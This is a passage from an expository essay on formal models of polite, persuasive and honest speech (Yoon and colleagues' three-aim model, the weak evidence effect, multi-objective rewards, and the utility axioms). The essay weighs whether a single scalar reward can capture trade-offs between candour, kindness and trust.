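The model also failed to match participants' judgments in two cases. When Bob wanted to be mean and said "amazing", participants concluded that the cake was below average, presumably because they heard sarcasm. The model doesn't account for sarcasm, so it could not reproduce this. Participants also thought that a truthful "amazing" was both honest and nice, but that a truthful "terrible" was honest and not especially mean. The model could not produce this asymmetry either, because Yoon and colleagues had treated niceness and meanness as exact opposites on one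 scale.

### The wish to seem honest and kind

In the calculation above, the guest hints only when his weight on informing falls between 0.35 and 0.42, a narrow range for something people do so often. *Talking with tact* could explain white lies but explained little about hints. Its follow-up, *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*, proposed that people hint when they want both to inform and to seem considerate.

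Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this into a third aim, self-presentation. A speaker who can't be both honest and kind about something bad can still show that he cares about both. His score for an utterance becomes

U = w₁ × ln P₁(s | u) + w₂ × (expected worth of the state, given u) + w₃ × ln P₁(φ | u) − cost(u).

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. φ (phi) is the mixture of aims that the speaker wants the listener to see in him, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informing. All the terms now refer to the pragmatic listener, who estimates both the state of the world and the speaker's motives. She considers the possibility that he is being kind, but not that he may be managing her opinion of him.

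The table of guests shows how this favours hints. Suppose the guest wants his friend to think he is balanced. If he says "terrible", she will be sure that he is candid. If he says "amazing", she will think there is a one in three chance that he is balanced, and if he says "not amazing", a one in two chance. The hint, "not amazing", therefore gives him the best chance of seeming balanced, even if his own weights lie outside the narrow range.

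A speaker who wants to look honest will sound more negative than one who is simply trying to inform. Listeners could always attribute his praise to kindness, so he does best to say harsh things that kindness can't explain. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this could make a whole group too critical.

The experiment testing the three aims together had 202 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read 12 scenarios. In one, Bob has given a poem recital, doesn't know how good it was, and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems. The scenario showed Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both. Nobody mentioned the third aim, self-presentation, to participants. Every participant saw each goal with each opinion. They picked what Ann would most likely say from two menus, one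 with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", which gave eight possible utterances.

When Ann wanted both to inform and to be kind, and the poem was bad, people often had her say that it wasn't terrible or wasn't bad. As the poem got worse, negation increased more sharply than when she only wanted to inform. The increase was also sharper than when she only wanted to be kind, but that difference was smaller, and its 95% interval nearly reached zero.

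Yoon and colleagues then compared the full model with versions that lacked one or two of the aims. They used *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under each model, averaged over all the weights the model allows. If a rival's Bayes factor against the full model has a natural logarithm of −11, the data are roughly 60,000 times less probable under the rival.

| Aims in the model | Variation explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
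|---|---|---|
| Informing, kindness, presentation | 97% | – |
| Informing, presentation | 96% | −11 |
| Informing, kindness | 92% | −25 |
| Informing only | 83% | −275 |
| Kindness, presentation | 23% | −864 |
| Presentation only | 23% | −874 |
| Kindness only | 22% | −886 |

Several models look almost equally good by the percentages, partly because participants hardly ever chose some replies, and those near-zero rates are easy to predict. The Bayes factors separate the models much better. Only the full model predicted participants' strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" for the worst poems when Ann had both goals.

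The result suggests that kindness matters less than one might expect. The best of the smaller models leaves kindness out but keeps the wish to look a certain way. The best-fitting weights in the full model support the same conclusion.

| Ann's goal | Informing | Kindness | Presentation | Mixture she wants to show (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
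| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weight on kindness is highest when Ann wants to be kind, as it should be. But within every row, presentation has the largest weight, even where the instructions mentioned only accurate feedback. People may be unable to avoid thinking about how they come across. The presentational term may also capture something the other terms leave out.

The weights change a lot when the model changes. In the version without presentation, an Ann with both goals puts 0.54 on informing and 0.46 on kindness, which is what a naive reader of the instructions would have guessed. Because the weights depend on the model and the unit of worth is arbitrary, it is unsafe to read them as measurements of how much people care about kindness. The experiment better supports comparisons within one model, such as the rise in the weight on kindness when the instructions make kindness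 a goal. Later studies build on such comparisons. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) allows the weights to differ between British and American speakers, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits the 2020 model to chatbots' replies.

The kindness term also covers only how good Bob will think his poem was once Ann has spoken, and leaves out any later effects on him. If he plans to read a bad poem at a wedding, a kind friend might warn him. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a kindness term that included future effects could help explain why informing someone is often the nice thing to do. Honesty and kindness would then conflict less often. Some of what looks like a balance between two aims would be a judgment about what is good for Bob, which is the kind of explanation that defenders of a single reward prefer.

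### Persuading, and saying what is useful

Other researchers have added the remaining aims in the same way. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a speaker who wants the listener to hold a particular belief, whether or not it is true. His score is the informing term plus β times the logarithm of the probability that she will hold that belief after hearing him. When β is zero, he only informs. The two terms favor the same utterances if the man's plan is good and different ones if it is poor.

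This explains why a weak argument can hurt the speaker's case. Suppose the man has said he wants his colleague's support, and the best thing he mentions about the plan is that it won't take long. She may reasonably conclude that the plan has no stronger merits. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

Barnett and colleagues tested it with a game in which five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides their average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. Suppose all lengths are equally likely and the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, the other four should average about 5 inches, so the average of all five is about 5.2 and his evidence helps him a little. If he picked his longest stick, the other four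 are between 1 and 6 inches and should average about 3.5, so the average of all five is about 4 and his evidence counts against him.

The 723 participants who completed the study first predicted which stick each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's case fell to an average of 34.7, where 50 is neutral. The others stayed at 50.1. The effect of a weak stick therefore depended on what participants thought the contestant was trying to do.

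The experiment is good evidence that listeners take account of a speaker's wish to persuade, but the formal comparison of models is weaker evidence. The main alternative was that people treat any evidence below some threshold of strength as bad news, without thinking about the contestant. Barnett and colleagues' model predicted the judgments better, but the margin was small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. People who expected weaker sticks may also have been less attentive in both parts of the game, though attention checks make that less likely.

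The game can't reveal how speakers weigh persuasion against truth, because a contestant can only show a real stick. Every move is equally truthful, so the informing term doesn't affect his choice. The man with the plan can exaggerate, so his colleague has to be more careful than the judge. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) models a listener who considers what a speaker stands to gain before believing him.

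Speakers also try to influence what people do, and true beliefs don't always lead to good decisions. In the game with coloured shapes, a listener who forms the right belief also picks the right object, so nobody can tell which of the two the speaker wanted. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) designed a game to distinguish a speaker who cares about beliefs from one who cares about actions, and considered a speaker who combines both aims. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues later used such a combination to explain an old dispute over Grice's maxims. In their model, truthfulness concerns the listener's beliefs, and relevance concerns how well she then acts.

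A parent who tells a two-year-old that the stove is hot, when it is off, gives up truthfulness for relevance. Suppose a remark scores 1 for truthfulness if it is true and 1 for relevance if it keeps the child away, and 0 otherwise. If relevance has weight r and truthfulness has weight 1 − r, "it's hot" scores r and "it's cold" scores 1 − r, so the parent says the false thing when r is above one half. An adult would understand that the stove is cold now but may be hot later, and telling them so serves both aims. Whether two aims conflict therefore depends on the listener and the available words, as well as on the aims.

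### Whether another term can explain anything

This family of models may be impossible to falsify. Researchers began with a term for informing and added one for kindness, then the wish to seem kind, then persuasion and usefulness. If people turned out to speak in some other way, researchers could add a term for that too. Critics of the single reward make much the same complaint about its defenders.

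The history of the 2020 model partly supports the suspicion. Yoon and colleagues arrived at their three aims over several rounds of preliminary experiments, in which a model closer to Brown and Levinson's theory did not describe the data well enough. They then registered the final model and their planned comparisons before running the experiment with 202 people, so they could fit the weights to the new data but not choose the aims to suit it.

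Bayes factors also penalize extra flexibility. Suppose one forecaster thinks Ann is equally likely to say any of the eight utterances, and a second gives "not terrible" a probability of one half. When a participant picks "not terrible", the second forecaster has given that choice four times the probability the first did, but tends to do worse when a participant picks something else. A model whose weights can produce almost any pattern is like the first forecaster, because most settings of those weights predict something that didn't happen. The three-aim model won despite this penalty.

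Yoon and colleagues found that a model with three aims describes people's choices better than models with only two of them. But they compared it only with models built from the same aims, not with one in which people repeat whatever polite phrase is customary. Their experiment therefore provides much weaker evidence that people choose by weighing aims at all.

A more demanding test is whether a term correctly predicts something it wasn't invented to explain. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg applied this test to self-presentation in *Taking others for granted*. In their game, 99 people imagined that they were on the way to a work meeting when a character asked them to deliver something, such as a letter, to a friend, which would make them late. The character's face showed how much it trusted them, and participants learned how easily each character changed its mind.

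If people cared only about the character and their own punctuality, the character's opinion of them should not affect what they do. If they also want the character to think well of them, they should take less trouble when it already does, or when nothing they do will change its mind. Participants delivered the item 50% of the time when the character's trust in them was high, 79% when it was moderate and 77% when it was low. They also delivered it less often to characters with fixed opinions (63%) than to those who were easily swayed (79%). When the character could not see them, they were much more likely to put the meeting first.

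This pattern suggests that the man may take more care over what he tells a wary colleague than one who already believes in him, which would disappoint anyone who hopes that trust makes people behave better. The evidence is limited because the predictions were not registered in advance and the participants had nothing at stake. Low trust also appeared on screen as an unhappy face, so some participants may have wanted to cheer the character up rather than improve its opinion of them.

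The models do less well when people can say whatever they like. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) reused the 2020 scenarios but let people and language models write their own replies. Of 1,248 replies, 527 evaluated the performance with an adjective, as in "it was good", and only 35 of those used negation to be polite. So speakers choosing their own words rarely use polite negation, the phrasing that best distinguished the three-aim model from its rivals. They may be pursuing the same aims in other ways, as when the guest praises the icing. To test this, a modeller would have to specify what each of countless remarks implies about the cake and about the speaker, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that building such an open-ended model is technically difficult.

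Habit is the most serious rival explanation of politeness. People say "sorry" even to objects they bump into, probably without calculating the effect. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* reports an experiment with an artificial language in which the polite form that worked best was not always the one that other speakers used most. Participants favoured the form that worked best but still drifted towards the usage they had recently seen. The paper concludes that people weigh expected benefits flexibly, within the limits of their thinking, and don't necessarily maximize them.

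This result is evidence against the view that speakers look only for the most effective words. It doesn't rule out a weighted score, because the paper's own model is a weighted combination of usefulness and the community's expectations. A defender of the single reward could say that fitting in is one more aim. If so, it should stop influencing speakers when nobody can notice whether they conform, whereas a habit of conforming should persist.

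## Several rewards kept apart

A designer who wants an artificial speaker to have several aims must decide when to combine them. She could score each remark for persuasion and trust and give the agent only the total as its reward, or she could give it both scores and let it combine them when it decides what to say. Vamplew and colleagues think she should give it both. They work in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where agents learn from vector rewards.

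An agent that receives both scores still has to choose one remark. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) assume that someone always turns each policy's list of scores into a single utility before the agent acts, even if only in a user's head. They therefore accept one number at the moment of choice, but are concerned with what the agent loses if the reward is already a single number when the agent receives it.

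### The argument from language

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce language, as the experiments on emergent communication suggest, but deny that it accounts for everything people do with language. Many animals share facts, warn each other and even lie, but people also talk to strengthen relationships, show emotion or personality, and persuade or mislead.

These purposes can conflict, as persuasion and long-term trust do in their example. They conclude that such sophisticated language "can only emerge" in an agent that wants more than a particular reward. The passage is short and reports no experiment, so its conclusion depends mostly on their general argument against scalar rewards, which begins with a point about weighted sums.

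### Three messages

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent maximizing a weighted sum can never reach some solutions, and that one of these may be the best compromise.

Suppose the man with the plan can send his colleague one of three messages. The scores are invented.

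| Message | Persuasion | Trust | Sum with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Frank | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Tactful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

All three messages are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other message beats them on one objective without losing on the other. A sensible person could pick any of them, and many would pick the tactful one. But no weighted sum ranks the tactful message first. If persuasion has weight w and trust has weight 1 − w, the pushy message scores 1 + 9w, the frank one scores 10 − 9w, and the tactful one always scores 5. The first two scores always add up to 11, so the higher one is at least 5.5.

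The tactful message loses because its scores fall slightly short of halfway between the extremes. If it scored 6 on each objective, it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 4/9 and 5/9.

The product of the two scores does select the tactful message, by 25 to 10, but the product is also a single number. If the designer gives the agent a reward of 25 for the tactful message and 10 for either of the others, an ordinary agent with a scalar reward will learn to be tactful. The example therefore rules out weighted sums but not scalar rewards. Silver and colleagues can accept this, since they gave weighted combinations as only one example of what a scalar can represent, alongside attitudes to risk.

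The tactful message would also have the highest sum if the designer first took the logarithm of each score. It would get 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, and the others 2.30 + 0 = 2.30. Whether a weighted sum misses the best compromise therefore depends on the scale she uses, and there is no obvious scale for trust. The product depends on the scale too. If she added 20 points to every score, the extremes would have the higher product, 630 to 625.

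### One conversation or many

With a rule such as the product, unlike a weighted sum, it matters whether the rule is applied before or after averaging across conversations. Suppose the man tosses a coin before each conversation and sends the pushy message on heads and the frank one on tails. On average he scores 5.5 for persuasion and 5.5 for trust. The product of these averages is 30.25, which beats the tactful message's 25. But the product in each conversation is 10, so his average product is also 10, and the tactful message wins.

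Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have a name for each way of calculating. Let G be the list of total scores from one conversation, E the average over many conversations, and u the utility function, here the product.

| Criterion | What the agent maximises | Coin toss | Tactful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | u(E[G]), the utility of the averages | 30.25 | 25 |
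| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[u(G)], the average utility | 10 | 25 |

The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning with non-linear utilities, notes that the problem in this case reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a scalar reward.

*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes the advice of Roijers and colleagues to average first when an agent will use a policy many times and its returns accumulate. A charity that emails a million strangers is in roughly that position. If it sent half of them a pushy appeal and half a frank one, its income and reputation would depend on the overall result. Average utility suits someone who cares how a single case turns out. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement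 Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment, who wants a good balance of cure and side effects in his own case, whatever the average across patients.

The man resembles the patient if he has one important conversation with his colleague. Flipping the coin would leave him either persuasive but distrusted or trusted but unpersuasive. If he talks to her every week for years, we could treat the whole relationship as one case. Alternating between pushy and frank messages would then give him balanced totals that are higher than those from tact. This assumes that trust adds up from week to week as donations do. A colleague who felt pushed last Monday may not believe a frank message this Monday, in which case the scores in the table no longer apply.

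The coin toss is a more serious problem for scalar rewards than the three messages were. Suppose each message earns a fixed reward whenever he sends it. Tossing the coin then earns, on average, the midpoint of the rewards for the pushy and frank messages, so it can never earn more than the better of them. No choice of rewards for single conversations can therefore reproduce the ranking by product of averages, which puts the coin above every single message. As Roijers and colleagues explain, a standard problem with one reward always has a best policy without randomness, whereas a non-linear utility may require some.

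A defender of the single reward could reply that the designer can treat the charity's whole campaign as one long episode and give a single reward at the end, based on total income and reputation. The agent would then learn to mix its appeals, but very slowly, because it would receive one number after a million emails, with no indication of which ones had helped.

The same question of timing arises within a conversation. Suppose the man makes two remarks, each with the scores of one of the three messages. If we multiply the scores of each remark separately, he does best to be tactful twice. If we instead add each score across the two remarks and then multiply the totals, two tactful remarks give 10 × 10 = 100, while one pushy and one frank remark give 11 × 11 = 121. He would then do best to talk in a natural way, making a strong pitch and then listing the risks.

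The value of his frank remark now depends on what came before it. After the pitch, it raises the product from 10 to 121. After another frank remark, it would raise it only from 10 to 40. An agent can't learn this from a fixed reward for each remark. It has to keep track of its totals so far, and the designer can then reward each remark by how much it increases the product.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Cai and colleagues, who show how to convert any problem that uses average utility into an ordinary one with a scalar reward and the same best policy, by adding information to what the agent observes. This strongly favours Silver's side wherever average utility is the right criterion. But Roijers and colleagues warn that such a conversion can multiply the number of situations the agent must learn about until the problem becomes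 intractable.

Mertens and colleagues, including Vamplew, argue that an agent may need to consider several timescales at once. They simulated three workers who share three toxic jobs over a 30-day month. A large dose can harm a worker in a day, and small doses can harm him over a month or many months. When the agent applied the utility function to each day separately, it kept workers on the jobs that matched their skills. When it maximised average utility per month, it rotated them and kept everyone's total near the safe limit, though doses sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When it maximised the utility of long-run averages, it protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one.

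An agent that considered all three timescales sacrificed the same worker even more often. Mertens and colleagues take this to mean that the problem was too hard and the employer needed more staff, which would not have been visible from one timescale. They ran each method three times and present the simulation as an illustration. The methods also used different learning algorithms, which may explain some of the difference in results.

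Speech plausibly has effects on several timescales too. An insult hurts at once, a conversation leaves an overall impression, and a reputation builds up over years. A friend hurt by one cruel remark would take little comfort in the speaker being kind on average. This makes it harder to write a suitable utility function, whichever form the reward takes.

### When priorities change

A scalar reward also fixes the balance between aims before the agent starts to learn. Suppose an agent has learned what to say about a bad cake with equal weights on informing and sparing feelings. In the earlier table, "a little dry" scored 6.5, while "dreadful" and "delicious" scored 5 each. The designer then raises the weight on informing to 0.8. An agent that learned only the totals has to learn again, because it can't tell which score of 5 came from informing. An agent that learned a separate score for each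 aim can recalculate immediately and say "dreadful", which now scores 8.

Vamplew and colleagues think this flexibility is part of intelligence. They point out that Silver and colleagues themselves describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals. An agent with a vector reward can pursue its current goal while learning what would serve other goals it might have later. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners could compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every price, then look up the right one each morning. Finding this set takes more computation than finding a single policy, but they need to do it only once.

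A defender of the single reward can account for some of these changes. If the friend mentions that she'll bake the cake for a wedding, she has told the guest a fact about the world, and an agent with one unchanging reward can learn to speak differently when it hears such facts. The objection is stronger when the priorities themselves change. A firm might decide after a scandal that its sales assistant should give more weight to trust, even though its customers haven't changed.

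Separate rewards help only with aims that someone thought to list. An agent with scores for persuasion and trust may have learned nothing about hurt feelings, so it too would need more training if the firm began to care about them. Vamplew and colleagues allow for this by proposing a "review-and-adjust cycle", in which an agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, and an overseer later reviews the results and can change the selection, the utility function or the problem itself.

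### Explaining a choice and designing a reward

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, imagine asking a robot why it ran into a vase instead of swerving. A robot with one learned value could answer only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. A robot with separate values could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.

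The fuller answer lets the owner find the mistake. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or it may have judged the risk correctly but given it too much weight. The same distinction matters when a speaker exaggerates. The man may have thought his colleague would never find out, or he may have expected her to find out but cared more about winning her support. She would probably forgive a misjudgment more easily.

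This is a good reason for an agent to keep separate estimates, but they need not come from separate rewards. Silver and colleagues point out that an agent can use signals other than reward, and can learn to predict what it will observe. An agent rewarded only for support might therefore still predict how much its colleague will trust it, and could mention that prediction when asked. A vector reward makes it more likely that the estimates exist and that people can tell what they refer to.

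Vamplew and colleagues also claim that people will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than to design one that covers everything they care about. Hayes and colleagues describe how designers usually arrive at a single reward. For a reservoir, designers might choose a large penalty for floods, a smaller one for failing to irrigate the fields, and a reward for electricity. They train the agent, then adjust the numbers and retrain it until it behaves acceptably. They never see most of the policies that other numbers would have produced, so they can't know how much better the agent could have done.

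With the three messages, a designer who starts with all the weight on trust gets the frank message. Raising the weight on persuasion to 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.49 changes nothing. Just past 0.5, the agent switches to the pushy message, and the persuasion score jumps from 1 to 10. No weight selects the tactful message, so she can't discover it by adjusting the weight, but she would notice it immediately if she saw all three pairs of scores. Roijers and colleagues add that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to state in advance how much of one aim they would give up for another.

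Hayes and colleagues describe how researchers trained a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions and found better policies. This supports looking at more than one way of combining the aims, though the researchers had good measures of speed and torque. A designer of an artificial speaker would have to measure trust, and splitting the reward into parts doesn't tell her how. Splitting it may even give a poor measure of trust more authority, because the measure will be labeled "trust".

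These practical arguments are among Vamplew and colleagues' most persuasive, but the group acknowledges that practical difficulties don't count against Silver and colleagues' claim. The claim could be true even if nobody could design a suitable reward or understand the agent that learned from it.

### Whether tact needs more than one reward

The earlier model of trust gives some reason to accept the claim that sophisticated language "can only emerge" when an agent wants more than a particular reward. A speaker who values trust only for the support it brings will lie when the relationship is about to end or when his listener is unlikely to find out. A speaker who also values trust for its own sake may stay honest in those cases. If sophisticated language includes being honest with people who can no longer help us, then a reward for support alone won't produce it.

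But a second aim doesn't require a second number. In that model, an honest round earns 1 and a lie that the listener believes earns 3. If the designer subtracts more than 2 for every lie, honesty earns more than lying in every round, including the last. The agent still receives a single number, which now covers honesty as well as support. Vamplew and colleagues' example shows why a speaker might need several aims, but they take it as a reason for a reward with several components, which is a separate change.

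A designer has to be able to detect lies whether she subtracts points for them from a single reward or scores honesty separately. The difficulty of observing trust is therefore not a reason to prefer either kind of reward.

Silver and colleagues could also deny that the designer has to mention trust at all. They would expect an agent to learn to protect trust as a means to reward, much as AlphaZero learned to balance competing aims in Go. This reply works better for a speaker who will spend a long time among people who talk to each other than for one who will soon leave.

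Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent with a scalar reward could conceivably develop rewards of its own, since evolution did something similar with animals. Such internal rewards would speed up learning, because the agent would get feedback on its colleague's trust today instead of waiting months for her support. They argue that designers would do better to build in several rewards than to hope that an agent discovers them. The advice is sensible, but in giving it they concede that sophisticated language could emerge from a scalar reward. Their sentence that begins with "can only emerge" ends with the weaker claim that a multi-objective origin is "far more likely".

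The weaker claim is plausible, and an experiment could test it. Researchers could train agents to persuade the same listeners repeatedly. Some agents would receive separate scores for persuasion and trust, and others would receive one number calculated from those scores. If the researchers chose a good formula and used average utility, both groups should eventually speak equally well. The agents with separate scores might learn sooner, and they should adapt faster when the formula changed. The experiment would support the stronger claim only if the agents with one number failed under every formula, however long they trained.

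Some preferences would rule out any suitable formula. Vamplew and colleagues say that no scalar can represent lexicographic orderings, which here would mean that persuasion counts only between messages that tie on trust. If the man would not give up any trust for any amount of support, those preferences would create the designer's problem before any agent began to learn.

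## Whether preferences about what to say fit on one scale

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences, selfish or kind, fit on a single scale if and only if the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. The scale is a utility function whose average value ranks every gamble as the person does. Reinforcement learning needs a fifth axiom because an agent usually receives a reward for each step, not just for a whole conversation.

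### Four axioms

Every remark is a gamble on how the hearer will take it. *Completeness* requires that for any two gambles, the guest either prefers one or finds them equally good, so he must be able to compare "dreadful" with "delicious". *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If he prefers "a little dry" to "dreadful" and "dreadful" to "delicious", he must also prefer "a little dry" to "delicious".

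*Independence* requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on a part they share. Suppose the friend is about to ask about either her cake or her new sofa, and the guest plans an answer to each. He will call the sofa lovely in any case. If he would rather call the cake "a little dry" than "dreadful", he should prefer the plan that contains "a little dry", however likely she is to ask about the sofa. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends the axiom with the example of a coin that has already landed, unseen, to decide which part of the gamble applies. If the coin picked the shared part, the choice makes no difference, and if it picked the other part, the person does best to have chosen what he prefers there.

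The guest prefers a hint that his friend takes well to silence, and silence to a hint that starts a quarrel. *Continuity* requires that, at some probability of a quarrel, he be indifferent between hinting and keeping quiet.

That break-even point also determines the utilities. If a successful hint has a utility of 1, a quarrel has a utility of 0, and the guest is indifferent between silence and a hint with a 70% chance of going well, then silence has a utility of 0.7. A hint with an 80% chance has a utility of 0.8, so he should hint. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

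The 0.7 represents which risks the guest would take, not how much kindness or honesty there is in silence. His preferences could therefore fit on one scale even if candour and kindness were entirely different kinds of thing.

### From whole conversations to single remarks

The theorem gives a number to each whole conversation, but most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues found the further condition a person's preferences must meet for such a reward to capture them, and called it temporal γ-indifference.

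Let t be one step of a conversation, meaning what the speaker hears and what he then says, and let X and Y be two ways the conversation could continue. The axiom requires a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that "t and then X" is better than "t and then Y" by γ(t) times as much as X is better than Y. Bowling and colleagues express "as much" through gambles. With γ short for γ(t), these two must be equally good:

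- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t and then X, and otherwise Y;
- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t and then Y, and otherwise X.

If γ is 1, both gambles have even odds. Let t be ten minutes of small talk, X some good news and Y a complaint. A speaker who is equally likely to deliver the good news or the complaint must be indifferent to which one the small talk delays.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

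u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where t·h is the step t followed by the rest of the conversation h, and an empty conversation is worth 0. So the value of any conversation is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. A first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but can't reverse it.

### Candour and kindness may not be comparable

Completeness excludes a guest who can't say whether a hurt is worse than a falsehood. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise this problem in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They suggest that the same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Likewise, "dreadful" may be more candid than "delicious"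 but less kind, without being better or worse overall.

A small improvement to one of two remarks can show whether someone finds them equally good or can't compare them. If the guest found the two exactly equal, saying "dreadful" in a slightly warmer tone should be enough to make him prefer it. If he still can't choose, he didn't find them equally good.

A defender of the single scale can't infer that the guest ranked the replies from the fact that he answers within a few seconds, because people also pick when they have no preference, and he might pick the other reply next week. A better defence uses Chang's own remark, since the occasion often supplies the respect in which to compare, as when the friend says she is baking the same cake for a wedding. An artificial speaker with one well-defined job might then have complete preferences, even though a person with a whole life to lead does not.

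Someone can also have gaps in their preferences and still know what to say. Suppose the guest is sure only that the weight on informing should lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and he prefers one reply to another when it scores higher at every weight in that range. With the scores in the first table of cake replies, "a little dry" scores higher than both alternatives at all of these weights. "Dreadful" and "delicious" remain unranked, because "delicious" scores higher below 0.5 and "dreadful" scores higher above it. This gap would affect his choice only if "a little dry" were unavailable.

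In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. A designer who gives an agent a single reward, however, has to supply the comparisons that the person hasn't made. If she picks a weight of 0.45, her agent will choose "a little dry" as the guest would, but it will also rank "delicious" above "dreadful", which the guest never did.

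### Honesty as a rule

Many people treat honesty as a limit on what they may say, not as something to trade for other goods. For example, the man with the plan could be allowed to persuade as much as he likes, provided that his honesty score averages at least 0 over his conversations. He has three possible messages, with invented scores, and can toss a coin before each conversation to decide which of two to use.

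| Message | Persuasion | Honesty | Keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pitch | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Exaggerated pitch | 3 | −1 | No |
| Volunteering a weakness | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even mix of plain pitch and weakness | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of exaggerated pitch and weakness | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

He prefers the plain pitch to the exaggerated one, which breaks the rule. Independence then requires him to prefer the plain pitch even when each is mixed with volunteering a weakness. But both mixes keep the rule, and the one with the exaggeration persuades more, so he prefers it. Exaggerating is acceptable to him only because he makes up for it in other conversations, so its value depends on what he says in them, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that agents with constraints can violate the axiom.

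A designer might try to replace the rule with a reward equal to the agent's persuasion score plus some number λ times its honesty score. If λ is below 1.5, exaggerating earns the most reward, so the agent always does it. If λ is above 1.5, volunteering weaknesses earns the most, and the agent never persuades anyone. At exactly 1.5, both messages and every mix of them earn the same reward, so the agent can choose the even mix but has no reason to prefer it to constant exaggeration.

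The single reward clearly fails here, but few people would call the man honest, because he offsets his exaggerations with confessions that nobody needed. The rule makes more sense as a way for a firm to keep its sales assistant's average error rate below some limit than as an account of what most people mean by honesty.

Consider a speaker who never lies and always chooses the most persuasive true remark. His preferences form a lexicographic ordering with honesty first, so he ranks a persuasive truth above a dull truth, and a dull truth above a lie. Continuity requires some chance of lying at which a gamble between the persuasive truth and the lie is exactly as good to him as the dull truth. No such chance exists, because he refuses the gamble if there is any chance of lying, even one in a million, and prefers it if the chance is zero.

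An agent with a large enough penalty for lying can behave like him. Suppose its reward is its gain in support minus 100 for each lie. It will lie only if a lie gains over 100 more than the best honest remark. If no lie can gain more than 50 over that remark, the agent will be as honest as the man. The designer therefore has to know in advance how much a lie could gain, because if one could win a contract worth 101 more than the truth, the agent will tell it.

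The imitation fails at much smaller gains when the speaker is unsure of his facts. Someone who quotes figures from memory might have a 1% chance of saying something false. If the penalty of 100 covers such mistakes, it lowers his expected reward by 1, so the agent will quote from memory whenever that gains more than 1. A speaker who put truth strictly first would check the figures for any reduction in risk. Persuasiveness would hardly ever affect what he said, since two remarks are almost never equally likely to be false.

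He could answer that the rule forbids lying, not being mistaken. This helps, but he would still need to say how confident he must be for an assertion to count as honest. Choosing that threshold looks a lot like deciding how much risk of falsehood a remark is worth.

Those who still find the strict rule reasonable can use Melvin Hausner's 1953 theory, which drops the continuity assumption and derives utilities with several dimensions. The man's preferences can then be represented exactly by a pair of numbers, one for honesty and one for persuasion, which he compares in that order. A single number can only approximate what this kind of speaker wants.

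### Trust and what came before

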